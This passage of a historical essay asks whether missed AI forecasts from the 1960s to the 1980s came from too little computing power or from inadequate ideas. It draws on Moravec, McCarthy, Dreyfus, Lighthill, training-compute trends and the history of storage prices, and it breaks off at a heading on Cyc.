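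None of this explains the missed dates of 1967, 1978 and 1980. Simon, Newell and Good made those forecasts before Moore's article appeared, and they don't seem to have assumed any particular rate of improvement. At Nordhaus's rates, computing became about 60 times cheaper between 1957 and 1967, the decade Simon and Newell's predictions covered. That is nearly twice the gain from doubling every two years. If their predictions failed for lack of computing, it was because their goals needed far more of it than they supposed.

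### How much computing did learning systems use?

Cheaper computing helps AI only if researchers use it. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to include learning, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, for example through a thousand citations or historical importance. They chose systems from 2020 onward largely by judgment.

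When a paper gave no figure for training compute, Sevilla and colleagues estimated it from the number of operations in one pass through the model, or from the hardware's speed and running time. They expect most estimates to be accurate to within a factor of about two. They counted only the final training run, because papers rarely report how many trial runs came before it.

The early trend is based on only 19 systems from before 2010. The line that best fits them on a logarithmic scale rises from about 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952 to 2 × 10¹⁴ in 2010, doubling every 21 months (95% interval 17 to 29 months). After 2010 the doubling time drops to about six months. By then researchers were training deep neural networks (networks with many layers) on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once.

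In late 2015 a group of much larger systems appeared, starting with the Go program AlphaGo. Large companies paid for these systems, and training compute in the group doubled about every ten months. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the group partly by eye, and they say the data allow other interpretations.

The growth has continued, with the training compute of the largest language models increasing fivefold a year since 2020, or doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take a machine doing a million FLOP/s about 16 trillion years.

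Most of the recent growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, which leaves a factor of only about 1.4 a year for cheaper computing. By contrast, between 1960 and 1990 the trend line from Sevilla and colleagues rises about 120,000-fold, nearly the same as the 110,000-fold gain in price-performance. If both figures are right, the computing for a typical notable training run cost about as much in 1990 as in 1960, after inflation. The match is partly luck, since the uncertainty in the doubling time allows a rise of anywhere from 5,000-fold to more than two-million-fold.

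### Were AI programs stuck at 1 MIPS?

Moravec's account of the same thirty years seems to contradict this growth. He wrote that the computing power available to AI programs "barely budged from 1 MIPS" between 1960 and 1990, because the budget for each machine fell as fast as machines improved.

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American defence money gave AI researchers access to machines that cost $10 million in the mid-1960s. Funding shrank after the Vietnam War. It recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but by then it was divided among many more research groups. By the late 1980s the typical machine was a $10,000 workstation.

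So the budget per machine fell about a thousandfold over about 22 years. At Nordhaus's rates, computing became about 1,400 times cheaper over the same years, which nearly offsets the smaller budget. (Nordhaus adjusted for inflation and Moravec apparently didn't, which could shift the comparison by a factor of about three.) By 1990 even a $1,000 computer ran at 1 MIPS, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper. Their machines then roughly doubled in speed every year, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. A later version of the account, *AI's Sudden Boil*, gives 1,000 MIPS for 2000.

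The early part of this plateau is doubtful, though the part from about 1970 is more convincing. Moravec credits both the IBM 704 and the PDP-1, a smaller computer of the early 1960s, with a good fraction of a MIPS. But the 704 did about 12,000 floating-point additions a second, and the PDP-1 did about 100,000 simpler additions. The typical AI machine of 1960 was probably no faster than a tenth of a MIPS, so speeds rose perhaps tenfold before the PDP-10 arrived.

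The early budgets are uncertain too. Moravec writes in his book chapter that AI researchers in the mid-1960s used ten-million-dollar supercomputers, but in his paper he describes the machines of that decade as medium-sized and costing a few million dollars. The basic PDP-1 sold for about $120,000.

Comparing machine speeds also misses some of the growth in computing power per researcher. A PDP-10 and a Sun-3 both ran at about 1 MIPS, but many people used a PDP-10 at the same time, whereas a Sun-3 often served one researcher.

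Computers outside AI also stopped getting faster. The median computer in Nordhaus's data ran at about 0.02 MIPS in the 1960s, half a MIPS in the 1970s, 1 MIPS in the 1980s and 270 MIPS in the 1990s. (These are medians of the models in his sample, not of the machines in use.) Between the 1970s and the 1980s, computers improved mostly by getting cheaper. By these medians, AI laboratories started out with computers several times faster than the norm and had ordinary ones by the end of the 1980s.

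### Would fewer researchers with bigger machines have done better?

Hanson asked Moravec whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one available to any AI researcher. If it depended on the fastest one, Moravec needed to show what that computer was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a supercomputer, before 1990.

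Moravec replied that the United States had only a handful of supercomputers, nearly all of them used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Even the national weather service had to use cheaper machines. He reckoned that all the money spent on AI computers over several decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer and kept it running. This is hard to reconcile with his ten-million-dollar machines of the mid-1960s. He thought a lesser reason was that McCarthy and others had taught their students that they didn't need more computing power.

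A few AI laboratories did receive Connection Machines. In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, the company that made them, trying to run a robot-mapping program on a model with 4,096 small processors. The processors passed data to one another slowly, and his program required a lot of communication because it repeatedly had to line up two grids. He tried about half a dozen arrangements and never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. He recalled that other users had the same experience and that the machines in AI laboratories got very little use.

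According to Moravec, other attempts to build cheap special-purpose supercomputers for robot vision went no better. Getting the hardware and its software working well enough to use took about five years, and by then an ordinary computer could supply the same computing power for less.

He estimated that pooling equipment, by taking it from 99% of AI sites and giving it to the other 1%, would have put that 1% about seven years ahead. He added that the political fallout would probably have cut the field's funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the remaining researchers would still be better off, since a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the people gives each ten times as much.

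Moravec's figure of seven years depends on computing power doubling every year, as he thought it did in 1998. At the average pace from 1960 to 1990, a doubling every 1.8 years, a hundredfold advantage equals about twelve years of progress.

Moravec's toy model assumes that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that speed is proportional to cost. Under these assumptions, a group of 1,000 researchers has fast enough machines in year 20, a group of 500 in year 19, a group of 125 in year 17, and a group of ten in year 14.

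Moravec's calculation left out the salaries saved by dismissing researchers. Dismissing half of them would free enough money to triple rather than double the computing for each who remained, and ten researchers could have nearly $20 million of computing each instead of $10 million. Spending the saved salaries on computing as well brings the dates forward by up to a year.

The assumption that speed is proportional to cost matters more. It was reasonable in 1998, but in the 1960s, under Grosch's law, ten times the money bought about a hundred times the speed. Pooling would therefore have bought much more speed then than the assumption implies, up to the speed of the fastest machine on sale. In the mid-1960s that was the Control Data 6600, which did about three million operations a second, only a few times more than a PDP-10. By 1976 the Cray-1 could do over a hundred million. So no laboratory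 could have bought a single machine faster than a few MIPS in the 1960s, but a rich enough one could have escaped the plateau from the mid-1970s.

Hanson also noticed that, by Moravec's reasoning, if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec did not reply to this point in the published exchange. When he presented his model, he had already argued that discoveries depend partly on luck, so a field needs enough people making attempts. That is plausible, but it also means that computing power alone did not set the pace of progress.

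Chess shows how much the best machines could do for a field. From 1960 onward, computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity, including some that were being tested before delivery to the weapons laboratories. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 256 special chips and examined 200 million positions a second. Moravec calculated that an ordinary computer would have needed about three million MIPS to match it, when a good personal computer had little more than 100. Even with such fast machines, computers reached Simon and Newell's goal thirty years late. With the chess methods of the time, no division of AI's budget could have met the 1967 date.

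### Did speed or knowledge set the pace?

Hanson also objected that many researchers had chosen problems limited by knowledge, not speed. Moravec answered that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had been badly wrong to think they could reach full intelligence by copying the conscious surface of human thought. He believed that most human thought is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge.

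Hanson asked whether faster hardware would speed up the gathering of knowledge, and Moravec gave no direct answer. He partly conceded the point by accepting that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but maintained that computing power was what held AI back at the time.

Moravec's examples don't settle whether faster computers were responsible for AI's progress. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, ran on a 15 MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits. It had also learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers, so its success could be due to the speed, the recordings or both. Moravec's best example comes from mathematical reasoning, which was closer to what the early AI researchers cared about. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture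 that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer. A 1 MIPS machine would have needed nearly five years, which is longer than most laboratories would spend on one proof, but not impossible.

Another commentator in the exchange, Włodzisław Duch, gave an example that supported Hanson. Japan's large Fifth Generation project of the 1980s advertised its machines by how many logical inferences they could make per second, and Duch thought not much came of it.

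### Does the plateau fit the training figures?

The plateau is in machine speed, while training compute is speed multiplied by running time. At a million FLOP/s, the line of Sevilla and colleagues corresponds to 0.7 seconds of training in 1960 and about 23 hours in 1990. Training compute could therefore have followed that line on 1 MIPS machines if runs had become about 100,000 times longer. The price of a 1 MIPS machine fell by about the same factor, so a day of computing in 1990 cost roughly what a second had cost in 1960. Long runs had also become easier to arrange, since a researcher could leave a personal workstation running overnight. Moravec had run learning programs on a few dozen machines for weeks over the holidays.

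The 0.7 seconds is best not taken literally. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM reported that his checkers program could learn to play better than he did in eight or ten hours of machine time. Ten hours on an IBM 704, at 12,000 operations a second, is about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP, several hundred times the line's value for that year. Starting from Samuel's program, training compute had to grow only about 200-fold to reach the line's value for 1990. A 1 MIPS machine is roughly 80 times faster than the 704, so runs had to become only two or three times longer. The plateau and the training series are compatible from either starting point, but the growth before 1990 could have come mostly from longer runs or mostly from the faster machines of the 1960s.

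The two accounts also describe different programs. Sevilla and colleagues included only systems that learn, while much of the AI research of those decades went into hand-written programs, which used no training compute. They also included only notable systems, whose builders may have had better machines than most. A learning program that failed because its machine was too slow would be unlikely to qualify as notable.

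The 1990s fit less well. If Moravec is right, AI machines became about a thousand times faster between 1990 and 2000, but the fitted line rises only about 50-fold. That would mean the typical notable training run shrank from a day to little more than an hour. Researchers who had been short of computing power for decades would presumably have used more of it once they had it. The fit uses 19 systems and treats the whole period before 2010 as a single trend, so it could easily obscure a faster rise after 1990. Researchers may also have used the extra speed to run more experiments, as Moravec's emphasis on trial and error would suggest, and a series that counts only final runs would not include those.

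## Did researchers at the time blame the machines or the ideas?

Most researchers blamed the ideas, if Moravec remembered correctly. In 2004 he recalled that the prevailing view in the 1970s was that existing computers were good enough and AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. He disagreed because he was trying to make a computer see, and his PDP-10 at Stanford, one of the machines on the 1 MIPS plateau, was hopelessly slow even at comparing two camera views to judge distance. He wrote up his argument in May 1976, and McCarthy, who ran the laboratory, replied within three weeks.

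### Moravec's estimate

Moravec started with vision because physiologists had studied the first layers of the visual system in some detail. These layers apply simple operations to the whole image, such as picking out edges or movement. Moravec assumed that the rest of the visual system computes as intensively as they do, and he used three figures:

- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million pixels.
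- The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, so each image goes through a thousand operations.
- The eye processes about ten images a second.

A person therefore performs 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a million-pixel image.

For the computer, he took one such operation, which sharpens a picture by subtracting the local average from each pixel. A tightly written program on the PDP-10 took at least ten seconds to do this for a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, about a sixteenth of a million, so a million pixels would take at least 160 seconds. The shortfall is then at least 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million.

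A program doesn't have to apply every operation to every part of every picture, so Moravec divided his estimate by roughly ten. He rounded the result to 100,000 PDP-10s, which makes the reduction a factor of 16. Better programming might have reduced it further. If the PDP-10 ran a million instructions a second, as he assumed, ten seconds allowed about 150 instructions per pixel, which is a lot for subtracting an average.

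He also made a second estimate, for the whole nervous system. If a machine can move to any of N equally likely states in a time t, he defined its compute power as

CP = log₂(N) / t

In one microsecond the PDP-10 could execute one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That is 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits a second. Moravec cut this to 8.5 million because the order of instructions often makes no difference to the result. For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each of which either fires or doesn't every millisecond, and got 40 trillion bits a second. The brain's figure is nearly five million times the PDP-10's, though Moravec described the ratio as about a million.

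This measure counts any unpredictable change as computing, so a source of random noise would score well. Moravec also measured the brain by its cells but the computer by its instructions. He pointed out that the PDP-10's processor might contain 100,000 switching devices, each able to change state in 100 nanoseconds. If someone rewired those devices for each task, the machine would reach 10¹² bits a second, 40 times less than the brain. Most of the millionfold gap therefore comes from using a general-purpose machine. Nobody knew which specialized circuits to build instead, so part of what Moravec counted as a shortage of speed was a shortage of designs.

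Later robots support his complaint more strongly than his estimate. Moravec recalled that robots began to drive long distances at speed in the 1990s, as the computers available to them improved from 1 MIPS to 100 MIPS. In 2004 his company was building vehicles that steered by sight using about a billion operations a second. Useful robot vision arrived on machines 100 to 1,000 times as fast as the PDP-10. Those robots saw much worse than people do, so they don't refute an estimate for human vision, but they show that researchers could make progress without a millionfold improvement.

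### Was he right about the price?

Moravec thought the gap could close by 1986. In 1976, about $1,000 bought a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million of them would cost a billion dollars. Prices usually fell a hundredfold per decade, but he expected the spread of microprocessors into cars and washing machines to speed this up, with prices falling a hundredfold in five years and another tenfold in the next five. A million dollars would then buy computing power equivalent to a human's.

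By Nordhaus's figures, computing became about nine times cheaper between 1975 and 1985, so Moravec was too optimistic by a factor of about a hundred. He had accused his colleagues of ignoring the shortage of computing, but the date he predicted was still badly wrong.

He also needed the million computers to work together, and he spent much of the essay designing a network to connect them. He calculated that the network's cost per processor would grow only as the square of the logarithm of the number of processors. His disappointing sabbatical with a 4,096-processor machine in 1992 suggests that he underestimated the difficulty of making processors work together, too.

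### With enough power, will anything fly?

Moravec compared AI to the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, just as animals show that intelligence is. With too little power for its weight, an aircraft is nearly impossible to design, but given enough power "a shingle will fly". Engineers could then improve the aerodynamics by experimenting with bad aeroplanes. He thought AI researchers were trying to design an optimal aeroplane from first principles because they had no engine. (Richard Sutton's later argument for relying on computation is similar.)

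The history of flight supports his argument less than he suggested. In December 1903 Samuel Langley's full-sized aircraft, with an engine of about 50 horsepower, fell into the Potomac River. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower. They had spent years working out control and wing shape with gliders and a wind tunnel, which made up for their much weaker engine. They still needed an engine, and decent ones hadn't existed for long, so the episode is a better example of power and design being needed together than of brute force.

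Moravec's own research gives a stronger reason to blame the machines. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), a less technical version of the essay, describes a program meant to drive a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera. The program took several minutes to process each picture, and testing a change often meant processing tens of pictures, which took hours. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so a single test would have taken days or weeks. Some of these ideas, such as taking pictures more often than every two feet, needed hardly any new programming, and Moravec was almost certain that they would improve the results.

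This is a clear case of physical delay, because he knew what he wanted to try and the machine was too slow to run it. But he was describing vision, and a researcher working on common-sense reasoning might not have had a list of ideas to try.

Moravec also complained that colleagues avoided the subject. He said many people in the early days of AI had suspected that their machines were much too small, but hoped that clever mathematics and better computers would soon make up the difference. When that failed, they stopped talking about it, partly from wishful thinking and partly because the field might lose its funding if it looked impractical. He also blamed snobbery, saying that leading researchers wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics. He asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building anything.

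If Moravec was right about the silence, published papers understate how much researchers worried about hardware. But he was seven when the field got its name in 1956, so he knew its early days only secondhand. People had raised the question by 1961, when Minsky and Shannon discussed on a panel whether existing machines were adequate.

### McCarthy's reply

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy doubted that even a billionfold increase in computing power would make the ideas of 1976 work, and he thought existing computers were fast enough. Moravec had written that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, which McCarthy called "simply false". But McCarthy also wrote that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase that Moravec wanted.

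These positions are consistent. A faster computer can greatly reduce the ingenuity a programmer needs, so it may shorten the work even if a cleverer program could run on a slower machine. The two men therefore agreed that more computing would help, but disagreed about whether anyone knew what programs to run.

McCarthy's challenge to demonstrate brute-force vision by running it slowly was harder to dismiss than he made it sound, because his figure of 160,000 seconds per image left out Moravec's saving of a factor of 16. With that saving, an image would take under three hours on the PDP-10 and little more than half an hour on the newer KL-10. Moravec kept the sentence about known solutions in the 1978 version but gave no example with it.

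But a slow demonstration is useful only to someone who already has the method. At McCarthy's figure of 32,000 seconds per image on the KL-10, a test on thirty images would take eleven days. A researcher comparing dozens of variants would need years. Moravec answers McCarthy on this point when he describes his vehicle program, although he doesn't present it as a reply.

McCarthy's billionfold machine now exists. A billion PDP-10s would carry out about 10¹⁵ instructions a second, and a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, does about that many low-precision arithmetic operations a second. Nobody has obtained human-level intelligence by running the reasoning programs of 1976 on such hardware, so McCarthy seems to have been right about them. It is harder to say whether the learning networks that later succeeded count as an idea of 1976. His claim that a PDP-10 would be enough, given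 the right program, has no support so far, though no one has shown that such a program is impossible.

By 1972 McCarthy estimated that human-level AI would take anywhere from five to five hundred years, because nobody had yet identified the main problems. His best-known remark on the subject is a joke about what it would require. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the joke to 1978 and lists the requirements as 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Other accounts give a shorter version from 1977, and Moravec remembered two Newtons and three Einsteins, so McCarthy may have told it more than once. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, so the joke's budget comes to about $600 million, close to Good's price for an artificial brain.

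### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had offered a different explanation eleven years before. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, argued that AI research repeatedly achieved dramatic early success and then stagnated. In 1956 a chess program had beaten a weak player on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, he wrote, programs had improved only enough to play poorly on a full-sized board. A ten-year-old novice had beaten the chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw in 35 moves. In machine translation, five government agencies had spent about $16 million over ten years and mostly learned how complicated language is.

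Dreyfus asked whether progress was getting steadily harder, as it does for an object approaching the speed of light, or whether the researchers were like a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon and can report progress all the way to the top. A faster machine would help in the first case but not in the second.

Dreyfus thought that much of AI was in the second. Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves estimated that a human chess player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move. According to Dreyfus, the player first notices something, such as an undefended rook, because it stands out from the board as a whole. Only then does the player start "counting out" moves and replies. A program could only count out. Its programmers used *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, to reduce the number of moves it examined, but every heuristic they had either discarded some good moves or left too many to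 examine.

Dreyfus concluded that significant progress on problems that require this kind of awareness must await "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing example. He therefore blamed the type of machine rather than its speed. He expanded the argument to book length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

AI researchers objected fiercely to Hubert Dreyfus's arguments. The Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* reproduces a reply by Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT. Papert accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist. He also said Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess was muddled. In 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess.

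The later history of chess shows that each side was partly right. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, which is hundreds of millions of times as many as Newell and his colleagues thought a person examined. Dreyfus was right that people play in some other way, but wrong to think that a machine had to do the same. He was also wrong about digital computers. Programs such as AlphaGo run on digital chips and use a neural network to pick out promising moves, which is at least roughly equivalent to noticing the rook.

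A distinction Dreyfus later drew with his brother Stuart fits this outcome better. Their article contrasts two early schools of AI. One manipulated symbols according to logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence. The other simulated neurons, used statistics and took learning as its model. AlphaGo's network belongs to the second school, so at least part of what the symbol-manipulating programs lacked was an idea that other researchers were already working on.

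### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Britain's Science Research Council had reason to ask what was holding AI back because researchers at Edinburgh wanted it to buy them a PDP-10, the machine that most American AI researchers used. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for his opinion, and he spent two months reading and talking to people. The council published his survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

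Lighthill found disappointment everywhere and singled out one general cause, researchers' failure to see the implications of the *combinatorial explosion*. This is the very rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as there are more things to combine. In automatic theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion quickly cancelled any advantage from faster computers.

He gave no worked example, but the arithmetic is short. If a program has b choices at each step and looks d steps ahead, it has to examine b^d sequences. A machine k times as fast can examine k times as many in the same time, which extends the search by

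log k / log b

steps. These are the gains for different numbers of choices:

| Choices at each step | Extra steps from a machine 1,000 times faster | Extra steps from a machine 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 35 (roughly a typical chess position) | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 250 (roughly a typical Go position) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

In chess, looking four steps ahead (two moves by each side) means examining about 1.5 million sequences. At a thousand sequences a second, this takes 25 minutes. Looking six steps ahead means examining 1.8 billion sequences, which takes three weeks at the same speed. A machine a thousand times faster would need about half an hour. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gain takes twenty years, so a chess program that examines every sequence can look about one step further ahead each decade.

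In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy replied to Lighthill that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that they used the word "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics.

Alpha-beta pruning, which several people including McCarthy devised independently in the 1950s, shows how much computation a good idea can save. It lets a program reject a move as soon as it finds one good reply, without examining the others. To look eight steps ahead in chess, a blind search examines about 2.3 trillion sequences. With pruning, a program that tries the best moves first examines only about three million. This 750,000-fold reduction is nearly the size of Moravec's gap, and hardware that doubled in speed every two years would take almost forty years to provide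 the same gain. In practice, a program can't reliably try the best moves first, so the reduction is smaller.

Pruning slows the combinatorial explosion but doesn't stop it. With perfect move ordering, a thousandfold faster machine can search nearly four steps further ahead in chess, instead of two without pruning.

But even one or two extra steps can be valuable. Moravec reported that in 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open against strong amateurs, running on a computer about 20 times as fast as those used by earlier chess programs. By the formula, a twentyfold gain in speed adds less than one step of blind search, or at most 1.7 steps with pruning. The programmers had also been improving the program's methods, so the win wasn't due to speed alone.

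McCarthy had bet £250 that a program would play better than an experienced amateur by 1978. He lost the bet that year when David Levy, a Scottish international master, beat the strong Northwestern program in a match. McCarthy expected master-level chess to require programs that could recognise patterns in a position and divide it into subproblems. Deep Blue's designers gave it a great deal of chess knowledge, but it won largely by searching. Moravec, who put his faith in computing power, was closer to right about chess than McCarthy.

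### Did Lighthill think faster machines would help?

Lighthill did mention shortages of computing, usually as a further reason for pessimism. He listed limited computer power among the reasons robots worked only in miniature worlds of chessboards and coloured blocks. The amount of computer time a program needed to tell everyday objects apart also discouraged him. The most admired program of the time, by Terry Winograd of MIT, responded to typed questions and commands about blocks on a table. Lighthill noted that a large computer was barely powerful enough for a slow conversation, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending the method to a much wider subject.

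He was probably right about that method. The programs that impressed him worked because people had written detailed knowledge of a narrow subject into them by hand, and he saw no general way around this. But the combinatorial explosion affects programs that examine combinations one by one, and a program can produce language without doing so. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, a language model with a billion parameters writes one such sequence in 40 billion operations. It never lists the alternatives, because training has already adjusted it to favour plausible sequences. The explosion is therefore a problem of method, which supports McCarthy, although training such a model takes an enormous amount of computing.

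Lighthill's dates were more accurate than the enthusiasts'. Respected scientists wrote to him in 1972 that an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. Lighthill reported a general view that learning systems able to handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in the 20th century, and he refused to speculate past 2000. But he was too pessimistic about particular tasks, such as reading handwriting, which he thought was completely out of reach for machines. By the 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read the amounts on cheques.

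McCarthy's review also gives a direct explanation for some of the failed forecasts. Every so often, he wrote, someone invents a general scheme that is supposed to solve any problem once it has the relevant knowledge. His example was the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, who then published predictions of what computers would achieve and when. He thought those goals might have been within reach if the scheme had been as good as its inventors believed. This fits Simon and Newell's reliance on the large computers of 1957. But McCarthy was a rival with schemes of his own, and he had no way to know how the General Problem Solver would have done with a million times the computing power.

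### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build a new kind of computer for AI. The project cost more than ¥50 billion and concentrated on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Its planners wanted machines that could make 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second, when the computers of the time managed perhaps 100,000 at best. They hoped these machines would understand speech, translate, and answer questions from large stores of knowledge.

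A critic in The New York Review of Books remarked that leading American researchers had talked 25 years earlier as if these ambitions were already close to fulfilment. The Americans had also hoped to extend their machines to every kind of problem that people think about, which the critic called as absurd as it had been then. But the critic acknowledged much progress since then in getting computers to handle written words, and even some spoken words, in tightly controlled settings.

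The engineers did well on speed. By 1992 they had built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and reported speeds on the order of 100 million inferences a second, around the bottom of the target range. The applications fell well short of the original hopes. Researchers used the machines to lay out circuits, compare protein sequences and reason about legal cases, and a theorem prover settled some open questions in algebra. Few people outside the project adopted the hardware, partly because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run logic programs well.

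A roughly thousandfold gain in speed did not produce general intelligence, but this may not count against Moravec, because the machines could still have been too slow by his standard. The planners equated one inference with 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, so 100 million inferences a second equals the speed of 10,000 to 100,000 PDP-10s. Moravec's reduced estimate for human vision was 100,000 PDP-10s, and he wanted about a million for the whole nervous system. By his later estimate of 100 trillion operations a second for the brain, the machines were at least a thousand times too slow.

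Moravec had proposed putting hardware first by building a general machine on which researchers could try many competing methods, whereas the Japanese planners chose the method in advance and designed the processors for it. If a logic program has ten choices at each step, a thousandfold gain in speed lets it search only three steps further. McCarthy had already listed a simple scheme for reasoning in logic among the general methods that had disappointed their inventors. Either man could have predicted the project's failure, Moravec because the machines were too slow and McCarthy because the method was inadequate, so the result doesn't show which of them was right.

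## How long did storage and usable data take to arrive?

In 1976, Moravec and McCarthy argued about whether slow computers or a lack of ideas was holding AI back. Neither said that the field was short of data, yet the learning systems that later succeeded needed millions of examples. To supply them, memory and disks had to become cheap and people had to digitize large numbers of pictures and documents, which happened at different times.

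### The price of a megabyte

Most histories of storage prices use data from John McCallum, a retired computer scientist who collected the lowest advertised prices he could find. Stanford's *Memory Prices* extends his series to the present and doesn't adjust the main figures for inflation. *Definition, History, Usage and Future of Computer Data Storage* (Lafayette, 2007) reprints part of McCallum's memory series next to a list of disk prices.

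Lafayette has no data for the 1960s, so the 1967 memory price in the table below comes from Newcastle University's *512MByte of Memory* (2004), and the 1967 disk price comes from Mearian's *CW@50* (2017), a history written for Computerworld. The 1956 and 1980 disk prices come from *Historical Notes*, a Canadian price list. The 2009 price is what Backblaze, a storage company, paid for its own drives, according to its *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*.

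| Memory | Dollars per megabyte | Disk | Dollars per megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 411 million | 1956 | 10,000 |
| 1967 | About 1.8 million | 1967 | 1,000 |
| 1979 | 6,704 | 1980 | 193 |
| 1989 | 184 | 1990 | 3.27 |
| 1999 | 0.78 | 2000 | 0.004 |
| 2007 | 0.08 | 2009 | 0.0001 |

The 1957 memory figure is the price of a single byte, $392, multiplied by about a million, not a price anyone paid for a megabyte. Licklider's 1960 figure of a dollar a bit works out to $8 million a megabyte. The 1967 figure comes from a machine with half a megabyte of memory, which cost £330,000 and weighed 2,720 kg.

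Memory prices fell fairly steadily. Bergal (2020) calculates from McCallum's data that they dropped tenfold about every five years between 1957 and 2018, though much more slowly after 2010. Disk prices fell only about fiftyfold between 1956 and 1980, halving roughly every four years, while the price of computing halved about every two years. Disk prices fell much faster after 1980. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* (2015) finds a tenfold drop every 4.6 years from 1985 to 2015. Someone in 1970 who extended the early disk trend to 2009 would have predicted a price about ten thousand times too high.

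Friese, Wiley and colleagues (2008) note in *Hard Disk Storage Deflation* that professional cost estimators, too, often assumed storage prices would stop falling at some floor. They tested this assumption on 318 prices of personal computer disks from 1996 to 2008. An estimator in 1996 might have set the floor at a tenth of that year's lowest price, but by 2002 every disk in the data was priced below it.

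Some buyers also paid more than the lowest advertised price. For 1987, *The five-minute rule thirty years later*, by Appuswamy, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, gives $5,000 for a megabyte of memory and about $160 for a megabyte on a large disk. Lafayette's memory price for the same year is $133, about 38 times lower. At Bergal's average rate, prices would take about eight years to fall that far, so a laboratory with a large computer could reach a given price years later than the table shows.

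There was also little early demand for more storage. IBM's first disk drive held 3.75 megabytes according to the Computer History Museum's *1956*, though the more common figure is five megabytes. History of Information's *IBM 305 RAMAC at U.S. Army Red River Arsenal* reports that IBM could have given the drive more capacity, but its marketing department objected because it did not know how to sell more storage.

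### Why did early researchers seldom ask for data?

The typical AI program of the 1960s had no use for large amounts of stored data. A programmer wrote the rules, and the program applied them to a problem that someone typed in. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that recommended treatments for infections, had about 600 rules, which fit in a small fraction of a megabyte.

Researchers in pattern recognition needed examples but worked with very few. Around 1960 Bill Highleyman of Bell Laboratories collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits, each a 12 × 12 grid of black or white squares, for a total of about 32,000 bytes. Other laboratories used the same set for years.

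Some people did see that a machine might need an enormous amount of knowledge. In 1960 the philosopher and translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel discussed the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a child looking for his toy box. A translator knows that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel concluded that a translating machine would need a universal encyclopedia, which he dismissed as completely unrealistic. He assumed people would have to supply the facts, an approach Douglas Lenat later tried.

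### Cyc

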